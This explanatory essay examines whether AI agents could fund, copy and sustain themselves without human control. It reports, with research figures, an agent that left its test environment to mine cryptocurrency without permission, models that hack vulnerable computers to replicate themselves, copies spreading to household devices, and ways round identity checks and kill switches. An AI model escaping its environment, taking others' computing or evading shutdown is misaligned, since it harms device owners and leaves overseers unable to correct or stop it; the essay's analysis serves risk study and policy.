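The best-known agent to have acquired money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on the social network X. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created it as performance art. According to Hu and Rong, the bot asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin. A meme coin called GOAT, which became popular because of the bot, then peaked at a valuation of $1 billion in December 2024. Meme coins are cryptocurrency tokens that people buy because of a joke or a craze, usually hoping to sell at a higher price.

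Hu and Rong say the bot issued the coin itself, but they collected their data on Spore.fun, not on Truth Terminal, so their account doesn't independently confirm this. In either case, the money came from one investor and many speculators. Andreessen presumably paid partly because a chatbot asking for funds was new, and the thousandth chatbot to ask would probably get nothing. So Truth Terminal shows that an agent can attract a large sum once, but not that it can earn a regular income.

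The Spore.fun experiment, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024, made reproduction depend on this way of raising money. Each agent issued a meme coin at birth and promoted it on X to pay for its computing. If the coin reached a valuation of $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If the coin did not reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent deleted itself. A parent passed its settings to its offspring with random changes, for example to how often it posted.

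An agent could reach the threshold and earn the right to reproduce without having anything like $500,000 to spend. A coin's valuation is its latest price multiplied by all the coins that could ever exist, so if there are a billion coins and somebody pays $5 for 10,000 of them, the valuation is $500,000.

The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. All 13 descendants were born and died in less than five months. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still alive, with a coin valued at $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet. Hu and Rong drew on blockchain records and interviews with the developers, so their evidence is better than that behind most claims about such agents. Reproduction worked as designed, but demand for the coins didn't last, and under the project's rules an agent could die just because its coin sold badly.

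People supplied much more than the first agent in Spore.fun, despite its motto that only AI should create AI. They wrote the rules, bought the coins and kept a switch that could shut down any agent. When automated traders bought up new coins as soon as they appeared and drove away ordinary buyers, the developers twice changed the launch procedure to protect later generations. The agents did change on their own in one respect. Adam and Eve had identical code, yet Adam rejected human involvement in designing its offspring and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute this difference to the agents' different exchanges with people on X. But the changes that kept the population alive came from the developers, so these agents fell well short of Qu and colleagues' fourth level. The agents also depended on X, which could limit their posts or suspend their accounts.

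Conway Research's *Automaton*, from February 2026, follows the full design more closely. Each Automaton creates a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to pay for its computing. If its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. If it has money to spare, it can rent another machine, put money into a new agent's wallet and write that agent's first instructions. It can also edit its own code, except for a few protected rules, including bans on harming and deceiving people. On paper, an Automaton has everything the fourth level requires.

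Conway Research says its Automaton is the first AI that can support itself, reproduce and evolve with no human involved. But a human installs it, writes its first instructions and can top up its wallet with a simple command. The project's creator buys the servers that the agents run on, and asks users to report faults for the team to fix. The agents use models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Conway Research's description of the program gives no earnings figures, so it provides no reason to believe that any Automaton has covered its costs, let alone paid for a child from its profits. The description is good evidence that somebody wants such an agent to exist and that the software for one is easy to get.

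Qu and colleagues observe that most agents of this kind have relied on a single source of income, usually meme coins. Demand for meme coins depends on fashion, and platforms can change their rules. A more durable agent would have to sell something people want for its own sake.

### What agents can earn by working

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether agents can do paid work. It has 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that eight months later Anthropic's Fable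 5 reached 16.1%, while Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%.

The evaluators could score only 218 of Fable 5's projects, because the American government restricted access to the model before they finished. If it had failed all the rest, it would still have scored 14.6%. Progress hasn't been uniform, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, less than many older systems. But an improvement from 2.5% to about 16% in eight months is large, so arguments based on the original score are out of date.

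The average project is worth $600. If an agent earned the full price for 16.1% of the projects it attempted, and nothing for the others, it would earn about $97 per attempt. With the invented costs in the earlier example, one attempt a day would easily cover everything. This is far too optimistic because the index only measures work done once the agent has the job and the client's files. A real freelancer has to find clients and win their trust, and one who delivered five unacceptable jobs for every good one would soon lose both. The successful projects may also be cheaper than average, and attempts at 3D design probably cost much more than $3. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together.

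An agent could protect its reputation by delivering only its good work, but current models seem bad at recognising which work is good. According to The Decoder, AI judges tried in place of the index's human judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building while the 3D model remained flawed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws. For an agent with no human supervisor, poor judgement of its own work may be a bigger obstacle than a low success rate.

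Running a business also requires an agent to stay reliable for weeks. Qu and colleagues consider this a central problem, because agents build on their own earlier output and small mistakes accumulate. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude manage an automated shop in the company's office for about a month. This was a longer test than a single commission, but Anthropic provided the premises and customers, which an independent agent would have to find itself. To fund itself, such a shop would also have to pay the cost of running Claude out of the profit on its goods.

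Qu and colleagues respond to doubts about income by arguing that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything. It could survive on one narrow kind of work, work only when prices were favourable, or hire people for what it does badly. A platform called RentAHuman already lets agents pay humans for physical tasks. This reasonably answers the claim that self-funding is impossible, but anyone can run the same model under supervision in the same niche. A supervised agent has someone to correct its mistakes, sign contracts and open a bank account, so it should usually outcompete an unsupervised one. The unsupervised agent would need a niche where supervision costs more than it is worth.

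Illegal work might provide one. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that adjusts its behaviour to increase revenue could drift into spam or fraud, even if its developer never intended this. Automaton's rules forbid it, but they only work if the model follows them. An agent can also obtain money without customers by mining cryptocurrency with someone else's computing power. In December 2025 scientists with links to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and done this without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

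### Tests of copying

An agent that can take computing power from other people doesn't have to cover its costs, so the ability to copy itself would matter even if agents earned very little. In an early test, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in five out of ten trials, and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* rightly stresses that the models were following instructions. The researchers also supplied the hardware, so the experiment mainly tested whether a model could install software and deal with errors.

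The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test called RepliBench, with 86 tasks in four areas of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models could do many parts of it and were improving quickly. AISI found them good at obtaining computing power but weaker at installing themselves on it and staying there.

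A model can be good at each step of copying itself and still fail at the whole task, because errors compound. If copying takes ten steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it completes all ten only about 11% of the time. A modest improvement at each step can therefore make a large difference. At 95% per step, the model completes all ten about 60% of the time.

Something like this seems to have happened within a year. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the entire sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The agent had to gain control of another computer and set up a working copy of a model there without human help. Live Science reports that over 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Both companies keep their models' weights private, so these figures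 presumably measure whether a model can carry out the copying, not whether it can obtain and copy its own weights.

The conditions favoured the agents. The website Live in the Future points out that the target computers were deliberately vulnerable and had suitable hardware, and that the agents were explicitly told to replicate. The 81% therefore isn't an estimate of how often an agent would succeed against a well-defended company. The increase from older to newer models is more informative, provided they faced comparable tasks. Agents might still spread with a low success rate. If each copy made 100 attempts before anyone shut it down, and 2% of them worked, it would leave two new copies on average, and the population would grow.

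People have often doubted that a replicating AI could spread far, because a large model needs expensive, relatively scarce processors whose owners watch them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic examine whether such an AI could use cheap household devices instead. They tested small models on the kind of hardware found in television boxes and smart appliances. A model with 9 billion weights got itself running on eight of the nine types they tried.

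A language model split across cheap devices would run slowly. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman's team joined 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion weights across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes.

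In a separate test, on an isolated network of eight simulated devices, a larger model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four out of five trials. Zhou and Freeman had left out some of the security that real devices may have, and they describe the result as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 is not one of the small models that might fit on such devices. Those models, with 30 billion weights or fewer, could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, and could not yet spread reliably. Saxton quotes the researchers' conclusion that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

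Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think small self-replicating models may be possible soon after. This is plausible because small models have improved quickly, but it extrapolates from a simplified test. Saxton's experiment illustrates how much less capable a very small model can be. He tested a model with a billion weights on the small computer that controls his lights, without connecting the model to anything. It wrote at a good speed and followed most instructions, but it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. A version four times as large needed more memory than the computer could spare.

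Outside experts disagree about how worrying the Anthropic results are. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calling the work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more troubled, because a worm that can improvise might take over devices that its author never planned for. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that the likelihood of autonomous spread was unknown but "not zero". Martin is right that running a small model on cheap hardware is not an emergency. But ordinary worms can't improvise, and the test on eight devices gives Li's concern some support.

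Even slow copying could produce a large population. Zhou and Freeman think the number of copies might double every few days. If it doubled every four days, a single copy could become a million in about 80 days, as long as there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody removed the copies faster. The population would be nearly useless as a business, because fifteen boxes at the measured speed produce about 34,000 tokens a day and would take a month to finish a job that required a million. But it wouldn't need to earn anything, because the devices' owners would be paying for the electricity.

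## Why someone would release an agent that nobody controls, and what deters them

Stolen computing power may keep an agent running, but it earns nothing for the person who released the agent. Anyone who builds an agent for profit will want to keep control of it so they can collect the earnings, correct mistakes, change the strategy when the market changes and stop the agent before it causes a lawsuit. It is therefore hard to see who would pay for an agent that nobody controls.

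The systems developers have built so far fit this objection. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of work that combines AI agents with blockchains, finds that existing systems are concentrated among agents that assist people. Agents that would fund their own operations from revenue on a blockchain are among the rarest. The survey describes these gaps as rich in opportunity, but such agents may be rare because few people want them.

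### Whether independence pays

Qu and colleagues reply that many of the risks to a working agent come from platforms, which suspend accounts, restrict access and change their policies. They expect an agent that depends on no single platform to earn its developer more in the long run, because it is harder to interrupt.

Interruptions are expensive, but an owner can guard against them without giving up control of the agent. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a month and has a 10% chance each month that a platform shuts it down for good. It lasts ten months on average and earns about $10,000. If it can move to another host whenever one closes its account, and the monthly risk falls to 2%, it lasts about 50 months on average and earns about $50,000. An agent with accounts at several hosts, and an off switch that only the owner holds, would survive the same closures and earn the same amount.

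Their second reply is that the developer can take a share of what independent copies earn. If the agent in this example sent back 20% of its earnings, the developer would receive $10,000, no more than the fragile agent earned. More copies would earn more, but an owner who kept control could also run many copies.

The developer also couldn't enforce the payments. An agent that takes 50 days to save up for a new copy would need 67 days if it paid a quarter of its surplus to the developer. If a faulty update made a copy stop paying, that copy could multiply faster than the others, and a developer who had given up control couldn't correct it. Qu and colleagues expect that arrangements that pay the developer will appear before fully independent copies do.

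Giving up control of an agent can benefit its owner when that control makes the business vulnerable. A court can order the owner to switch off the agent or hand over its money, and a criminal can demand the same at gunpoint, but an owner who has given up control can't comply. For example, an unlicensed online casino that ran itself could keep operating after its founder was arrested. This advantage matters mainly to people whose business is illegal or likely to become so.

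A company that sells computing to agents can also profit from independent ones without owning any. *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, from COAI Research, reports that the makers of Automaton describe a cloud service where agents would rent servers and buy access to models without a person opening an account. The service would collect its fees whether or not anyone controlled the agents. It would still need people to create the first agents and give them money, and it could close the agents' accounts.

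The profit motive therefore mostly encourages automation that its owner controls and outsiders find hard to interrupt. But software that can survive the loss of any host needs little more to survive the loss of its owner. If the owner dies, loses the password or loses interest, the software could keep running with nobody in control, even if the owner never intended that.

### Giving up control to win trust

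The best commercial argument for making an agent independent is that people will trust it more than they would trust a human. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who had deployed agents that hold their own keys, analysed ten recordings of talks and panels, and found that trust was the main motive. Cryptocurrency investors often worry that a project's founders will sell their own coins and disappear. One developer said people trust an agent more because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped."

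Many ordinary businesses also benefit from giving up some control. A shop with a safe that its staff can't open is less attractive to robbers, and a seller who leaves the buyer's money with a third party until delivery will find more buyers. Customers may likewise pay more for an agent that its developer can't rig, in which case the developer could earn more by giving up control of it.

However, a developer can give these customers the protection they need from theft and tampering without making the agent impossible to stop. The developer could give up the power to take deposits but keep a switch that halts the agent and returns everyone's money. Another interviewee described a system in which one key holder, several acting together, or a vote of members can govern an agent's updates. Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose, since it leaves humans in control. That seems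 true if the developer alone holds the switch, but much less so if five out of nine customers must agree to use it.

Customers may also be wrong to trust the agent. In Spore.fun, attackers flooded an agent's social media feed with messages about a coin until the agent treated the coin as its own. Someone who deposits money with such an agent is protected from a dishonest developer, but not from anyone who can fool a language model. After a few expensive failures, customers would probably want somebody to be able to intervene.

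The study is good evidence of what builders say but weaker evidence of their motives. Hu and colleagues recruited by contacting known developers and asking for referrals, so most interviewees were probably enthusiasts. People whose projects sell coins also have a reason to talk about trust. One interviewee said that experienced cryptocurrency users treat the money they put into an agent as a game token and don't much care if they lose it. Those buyers are presumably looking for entertainment or a quick profit.

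### Motives other than profit

Some builders want independent agents on principle. The makers of Automaton, quoted by COAI Research, complain that people have built minds that can think but "have not let them act for themselves." In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes an economy in which agents are the peers of humans, and argues that agents will remain tools as long as they depend on human intermediaries.

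Xu also argues that an agent might pay a tenth of a cent for one call to a model, while a card payment costs at least 30 cents in fees and a person's approval costs even more. That is a good reason to let software make small payments without asking, but not to remove its owner. A company can give a driver a fuel card with a monthly limit and still own the lorry. Allen and colleagues add that AI agents can already use conventional payment systems through software.

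Others act out of distrust of institutions. Hu and colleagues' interviewees spoke of corrupt insiders and concentrated power, and one said that an agent can keep carrying out a policy while people come and go. This motive leads more directly than any other to an agent that nobody controls, because someone who distrusts institutions may want a program that outlasts its maker and resists later interference.

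Qu and colleagues' third reply is that somebody may release an independent agent out of scientific curiosity, as an open-ended experiment. They compare this with the beginnings of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and GNU, a free operating system. These cases show that people release important things without expecting payment. But the Web and GNU were tools that other people chose to run, and neither could earn money or start new copies of itself. Bitcoin is a closer comparison because its network kept running after its anonymous creator withdrew, but only because thousands of people chose to maintain it. A researcher can also learn a great deal without giving up control, for example by testing whether an agent can survive without help while keeping the ability to shut it down.

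For an artist, the lack of control may be the point of the work. The blockchain research group Flashbots made *Set The Pet Rock Free*, an artistic experiment that put an agent inside a sealed area of a processor. Truth Terminal also began as performance art. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, the best-known artist in this field, compared it to "a horny teenage boy with a penchant for blowing up letterboxes when bored." After the bot acquired a fortune, he wanted more human control over it and considered setting up a charitable trust with a board of trustees to guide it.

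Being the first to release such an agent also brings fame, which people in this field can quickly turn into money. Agents with their own wallets had a total market value of $10 billion by December 2024, according to figures that Hu and colleagues cite. But anyone who wants credit for releasing an uncontrollable agent has to be identifiable, which makes them easier to sue.

The instructions that criminals send to malicious software can lead the police to them, and an agent that needs no instructions removes that trail. But a criminal who wants the profits still has to receive the money, which leaves another trail. Cutting all contact with the agent suits someone who wants to cause damage and expects nothing in return. A hostile government might want that, but it would usually also want a way to stop the agent before it harmed the government's own side.

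### How many willing people it takes

Most people with the skill to release an independent agent therefore have little reason to do it, but a few exceptions may be enough for one to be released. If 1,000 actors each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of releasing one, the chance of at least one release would be about 63% in a year (1 − 0.999^1000) and more than 99% over five years. In this calculation, the outcome depends on the least cautious developer and hardly at all on how cautious the typical one is. Qu and colleagues similarly say that central control affects how common such agents become, but not whether they exist.

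The 0.1% is an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the true figure. The result also depends on the assumption that actors decide independently. Suppose instead that nobody has the necessary tools in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth year everyone has them and each actor has a 1% chance of using them. Each actor's average chance is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of at least one release in any given year falls to about 10%, and a year with releases would have about ten of them.

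Real developers share many conditions. A prosecution, for example, would frighten many of them at the same time, while one successful release with public code would make the next one easier. Shared conditions like these could make a first release less likely in any one year but several releases at once more likely.

Releasing an agent is also much easier than keeping it running. If 1,000 independent actors each had a 0.1% chance of releasing an agent in a given year, there would be one release a year on average. If only one release in 20 lasted, the chance of a lasting release would be about 5% a year, or roughly 63% over 20 years. Early failure seems common among the agents released so far, since all 13 descendants in Spore.fun died within five months. Survival should become easier as models improve, although hosting companies will also get better at finding agents.

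Qu and colleagues warn against dismissing such agents just because they are rare, noting that early malware also seemed marginal at first. The warning is fair for an agent that copies itself faster than people remove it, but an agent that runs out of money after a month is unimportant as well as rare.

### Liability

Current law generally holds the people behind AI software responsible for the harm it does. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability suit proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. Some developers of independent agents expect to be held responsible too. One told Hu and colleagues that someone else had launched the coin associated with the team's agent, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does."

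If responsibility depends on control, a developer might try to escape responsibility by giving up control. Courts would probably resist this, since releasing something dangerous and making it impossible to recall looks worse than keeping control of it. Automaton's licence disclaims all warranties, as COAI Research notes, but a software licence generally binds only the people who accept it, not a stranger the agent defrauds.

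Tracing the harm to a person may be the harder problem. Qu and colleagues argue that a court may struggle to connect what an agent did with any choice its developer made after several generations of copies have rewritten their own strategies. They suggest that courts should be able to seize the agent's funds, and that anyone who materially enabled the release or benefited from it should remain liable. They consider giving agents a limited legal status so that people can sue them, but warn that full legal personhood could shield developers from liability.

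Seizing the funds could be difficult, because nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. But the agents that Conway Research describes would pay in stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the dollar, and the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them. Taking a share of the copies' earnings makes independent agents most profitable for a developer, but it also makes the developer easiest to hold liable, because it leaves a record that they benefited.

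Hu and colleagues are more pessimistic about the law. They point out that these agents run on networks that cross borders, that sealed hardware resists interference, that punishing the developer doesn't stop the agent, and that nobody can sue the agent itself. These are good reasons to doubt that a court could stop an agent after its release. But deterrence works before the release, on a developer who lives in a particular country and has assets. It should work well on companies, less well on hobbyists with few assets, and hardly at all on people who are confident of staying anonymous.

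### Identity checks

Banks and card companies ask for documents that an agent can't obtain. Xu considers these checks insurmountable for agents and recommends using blockchains to avoid them. An agent with cryptocurrency can already buy access to language models through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, and Qu and colleagues report that some cloud services also accept cryptocurrency.

A willing developer can defeat an identity check by opening an account with a real passport and giving the agent the password. The check then doesn't stop the agent. Its main value is probably that it puts a name on record, which makes the threat of liability more credible. An agent can also get past tests that distinguish people from software by hiring a person to take them.

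Qu and colleagues also propose that companies watch for software that rents computers in unusual patterns. This could work even if the agent's documents were valid, because an agent has to keep acquiring servers to keep replicating. Hu and colleagues describe a proposal called "Know Your Agent", under which each agent would have a registered identity and a record of its conduct, and networks could restrict or expel agents that behaved badly. For this to deter anyone, hosts would have to refuse unregistered agents, even though they could charge more for accepting them.

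The companies that supply the models and data probably have the most power over these agents at present. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said most agents collapse when somebody cuts off their data or their access to a model. But another warned that it is technically very difficult to prove an agent has shut down for good and won't restart elsewhere. An agent that runs an openly available model on rented hardware would escape this kind of control, though it would still need the hardware.

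### Red lines and the EU code of practice

Scientists have tried to establish a norm against self-replication. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 after a conference in California, calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their number. The principle allows self-replication under control and sets no penalty for violations.

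The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, went further in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* lists "Autonomous Replication or Improvement" first. According to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'*, the statement rules out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance." The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the 24 signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

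The wording requires human assistance as well as approval, so a developer couldn't satisfy it by approving all future copies in advance. EternalSeedBox and Automaton would both cross the line. The wording also covers what a system is able to do, even if it never does it, and tests since 2024 suggest that several models already have some ability to copy themselves. If an ability shown only in a prepared test counts, developers have crossed the line repeatedly without consequences. The statement seems more useful as evidence that Chinese and Western scientists agree on the danger than as a deterrent.

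Governments have been less specific. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to set thresholds for severe AI risks. It also reports that AI companies promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. That promise is voluntary, and each company judges its own models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force, because companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it meets the code, covers loss of control, including cases in which people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An agent that paid for its servers by writing blog posts would fall far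 below that threshold. The safety duties also fall on companies that provide the most advanced models, whereas the person who releases an independent agent may only have written a small program that uses one.

### What the AI companies' frameworks provide

The leading companies publish their own rules about which AI abilities would require stronger safeguards. Later versions of the three best-known sets of rules all gave autonomous replication less prominence than earlier versions did.

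Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, counted early signs of self-replication among the triggers for stricter safeguards. The October 2024 version turned this into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds, none of them for autonomous replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns automated research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, which might include a model that secretly copied itself out of the company. But a model that could earn money and replicate outside the company on a user's instructions wouldn't meet that threshold on that basis alone.

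The policy also commits Anthropic to less than it used to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

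OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked "model autonomy", which included the ability to survive and replicate without help. In April 2025 the company moved autonomous replication to its "research categories", which are areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger meets the criteria if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

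Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety policy closely, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomous replication. His objection is stronger now that researchers have measured replication in several tests. Although the test conditions made replication easier for the agents, the results make it harder to argue that the danger can't be measured.

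OpenAI's later governance framework restores part of what the company had moved. One example in the highest of its three tiers for loss of control is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures." OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

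Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 had the most direct threshold of the three. It applied to a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version removed this threshold and added levels for a model's ability to deceive and to undermine human control. The change may reflect a view that replication is dangerous mainly when a model does it against its developer's wishes. That view leaves out the case in which a person tells the model to replicate and then gives up control of it.

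Even a strict threshold would bind only the company that adopted it. A company can block an agent that uses its model over the internet, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. As openly available models become more capable, these frameworks can do less to stop someone who has decided to release an independent agent.

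## What an AI population would need to survive without people

An agent that ignores every company's rules still depends on chips, electricity and cables that people make and maintain. If those people stopped working, the agent would stop too, however many copies it had. A self-sufficient AI population wouldn't have this weakness, because it would have its own mines, power stations, chip factories and robots.

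In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra proposed as a milestone an AI population that could survive without people. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. People kept arguing about whether companies had already built "artificial general intelligence", and she wanted a milestone that was easier to agree on. AIs would reach it if, after a plague killed everyone, they could keep their machines running and keep increasing their numbers. Their numbers could grow for a while if they made their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would need more chips, buildings and power stations.

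Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop running. But she thinks AIs might take power before the milestone, while they still depend on people for physical work.

### Ability and deployment

AIs could have the skills for every necessary job and still fail Cotra's test. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes AIs that could run the power supply by themselves, in a world where people still build and maintain the power stations. If everyone died, these AIs might not be able to build robots and get them to the power stations before the grid failed.

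She expects this gap between ability and use to last no more than a couple of years. Once AIs can handle every part of their own production, she expects AI companies, chip plants and makers of chip equipment to race to automate. AI companies are keen on new technology, and they could take over the work of suppliers who moved too slowly. Such a short delay is plausible for chip design, where companies can adopt new software quickly, but less so for power stations and mines, which governments regulate closely and which mostly serve other customers.

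An owner might still be able to switch off a self-sufficient population, even though it would carry on if the owner died. A government could prevent self-sufficiency while keeping most automation by reserving one essential job for people, such as restarting power stations after a fault.

### What would have to run unattended

Nobody seems to have counted the people who keep AI running, from the mines to the data centres. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a June 2026 discussion, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argue mostly from examples. Cotra says she would like somebody to map the whole system and record which jobs people do and which robots do.

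Electricity is the most urgent need. On an ordinary day a power station needs only a small crew, but people also supply the fuel, repair faults and rebuild power lines after storms. A gas-fired station shuts down soon after its pipeline stops delivering gas. Solar panels need no fuel, but somebody has to replace their electronics, and a data centre that relied on them would need batteries for the night. If everybody vanished today, most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks.

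Inside the data centres, technicians replace failed processors and cables and maintain the cooling pumps and fans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI population runs on a million processors that last five years on average. It would have to install about 550 new ones a day to stay the same size. A robot might learn to install them, but the population would also need a source of new processors.

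That source is a chip plant, and designers of self-replicating machines have always found electronics the hardest parts to make. Lee thinks machines already do most of the routine work in these plants. People are there largely to fix the machines, which takes very specific knowledge. The plants also depend on equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. An AI population that could run a chip plant but couldn't make these machines would last only until the existing ones wore out.

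Chip makers need very pure quartz, mainly for the crucibles in which they melt silicon, and only a few mines supply it. They also need copper and many other metals from mines around the world. At each mine, people operate and repair the machinery and deal with whatever the machines can't handle. Cotra points out that an AI population that kept growing would use up its sources of material and energy and have to keep finding new ones.

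Driverless vehicles could do much of the driving between all of these sites, but Lee notes that a driverless truck still needs somebody to unload it. He also mentions workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl under buildings to connect them.

Robots would have to do all this physical work, and also build and repair each other. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need between 40,000 and 120,000 workers, after about 40,000 others had built the factories. These figures leave out the people who make the parts. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble others of its kind in less than two years, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Such a robot could replace people on the final assembly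 line, but like von Neumann's machine in its stockroom, it would need a supply of finished parts.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages that a sector of the economy could pass through as machines improve. A sector's stage depends on how much it would still produce if all the people were removed. Farming today would produce nothing, because tractors don't plough by themselves. Without machines, farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their harvest. The two losses add up to more than 100% because most of the harvest depends on both people and machines.

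The table starts from a sector that produces 100 units with both people and machines. The farming row follows Cotra's description, and the numbers in the other rows are invented.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Under 10 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 10 |
| Parity | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the machines would harm it more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when people only hinder the work, as they already do in chess, where a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner.

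Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip plants to power stations. She thinks AIs are close to adequacy in research and may have reached it already. Nobody would notice immediately, because no company would hand its research to AIs that were barely adequate. But she guesses that progress would stop within weeks if AI agents replaced all the researchers today. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year.

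Adequacy in AI production isn't quite enough for self-sufficiency. If the population with a million processors could make only 50,000 new ones a year without people, it would shrink towards 250,000 processors. It might shrink further, because an industry that size might be too small to make everything it needed. A chip plant could also look adequate for months while it used up stored materials. To pass Cotra's test, the whole system has to replace what wears out, including the machines that make the replacements, and have capacity left over to grow.

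Cotra expects AIs that are better than people at research to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Adequacy in production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Much of her disagreement with Lee is about how long this would take.

### Yamakawa's 21 technologies

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive for long without help. Seven concern hardware, including self-repair, the supply of spare parts and self-replication. Three concern energy and materials, two sensing, four learning, and five communication and ethics.

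Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, then asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). The chatbots rated each one separately for AI with people on hand to help, AI with remote help, AI alone on Earth and AI alone in space. Yamakawa concluded that full independence would probably take more than a century without human support, mainly because of the hardware. Even with full support, it might take several decades.

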